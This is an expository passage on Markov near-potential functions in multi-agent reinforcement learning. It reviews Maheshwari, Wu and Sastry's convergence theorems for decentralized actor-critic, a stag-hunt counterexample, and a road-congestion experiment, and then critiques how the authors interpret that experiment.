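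Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, therefore let the permitted mismatch shrink with the size of the deviation. For a closeness parameter $\ell$, they require

$$\big|\big[\Phi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big] - \big[V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)\big]\big| \le \ell\,\|\pi_i' - \pi_i\|.$$

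They call such a $\Phi$ a Markov near-potential function. When an agent changes its policy in any direction, the slope of $\Phi$ differs from the slope of that agent's value by at most $\ell$. Two policies of the same agent are at most $\sqrt{2S}$ apart, so a near-potential function also gives $\alpha \le \ell\sqrt{2S}$. Every finite game has one, because values change at a bounded rate, so even a constant function works for a large enough $\ell$.

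Maheshwari and colleagues use this idea to analyse the two-speed method from the fourth section without assuming an exact potential. Each agent's policy moves slowly towards the action that looks best. In continuous time, $\Phi$ rises whenever some agent could gain a lot compared with $\ell$ and the amount of random exploration. The agents therefore keep returning to approximate equilibria, though they may leave again.

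Their first theorem shows that the policies converge to the set where $\Phi$ is at least the lowest value it takes at these approximate equilibria. Even with an exact potential, this set can contain joint policies far from any equilibrium. In the stag hunt, $\Phi$ is $-4/3$ at the mixed equilibrium. If one hunter always hunts hare and the other hunts the stag half the time, $\Phi$ is $-1$, so the set includes this joint policy. Yet the second hunter could gain 1 by always hunting hare.

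The second theorem is stronger. If the game has finitely many equilibria, $\Phi$ changes at a limited rate, and both $\ell$ and the exploration are small enough, the policies end up near a single equilibrium, and their distance from it shrinks to zero as $\ell$ and the exploration do. Neither theorem gives a rate.

In the experiment, four travellers repeatedly chose between two roads. A road became unsafe with probability 0.8 if more than two travellers used it and 0.2 otherwise, and the congestion penalty doubled on an unsafe road. Each traveller received the group's total reward plus its own reward multiplied by a weight. The weights were $K/4$, $K/2$, $3K/4$ and $K$, with $K$ set to 10, 100, 500 or 1,000. With $K = 10$ and 5% exploration, the possible gain from deviating fell close to zero. It was larger with more exploration and with higher $K$.

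Maheshwari and colleagues take the good result at $K = 10$ as a sign that the closeness parameter is very small. But even at that value, the travellers weight their own rewards between 2.5 and 10 times as heavily as the group's total, so the game is hardly close to a team game. Raising $K$ also raises the rewards, which makes the possible gains larger even if the policies stay the same. At $K = 1{,}000$, dividing each traveller's reward by its weight leaves almost exactly a congestion game in each state, so the immediate rewards nearly have a weighted potential there too.
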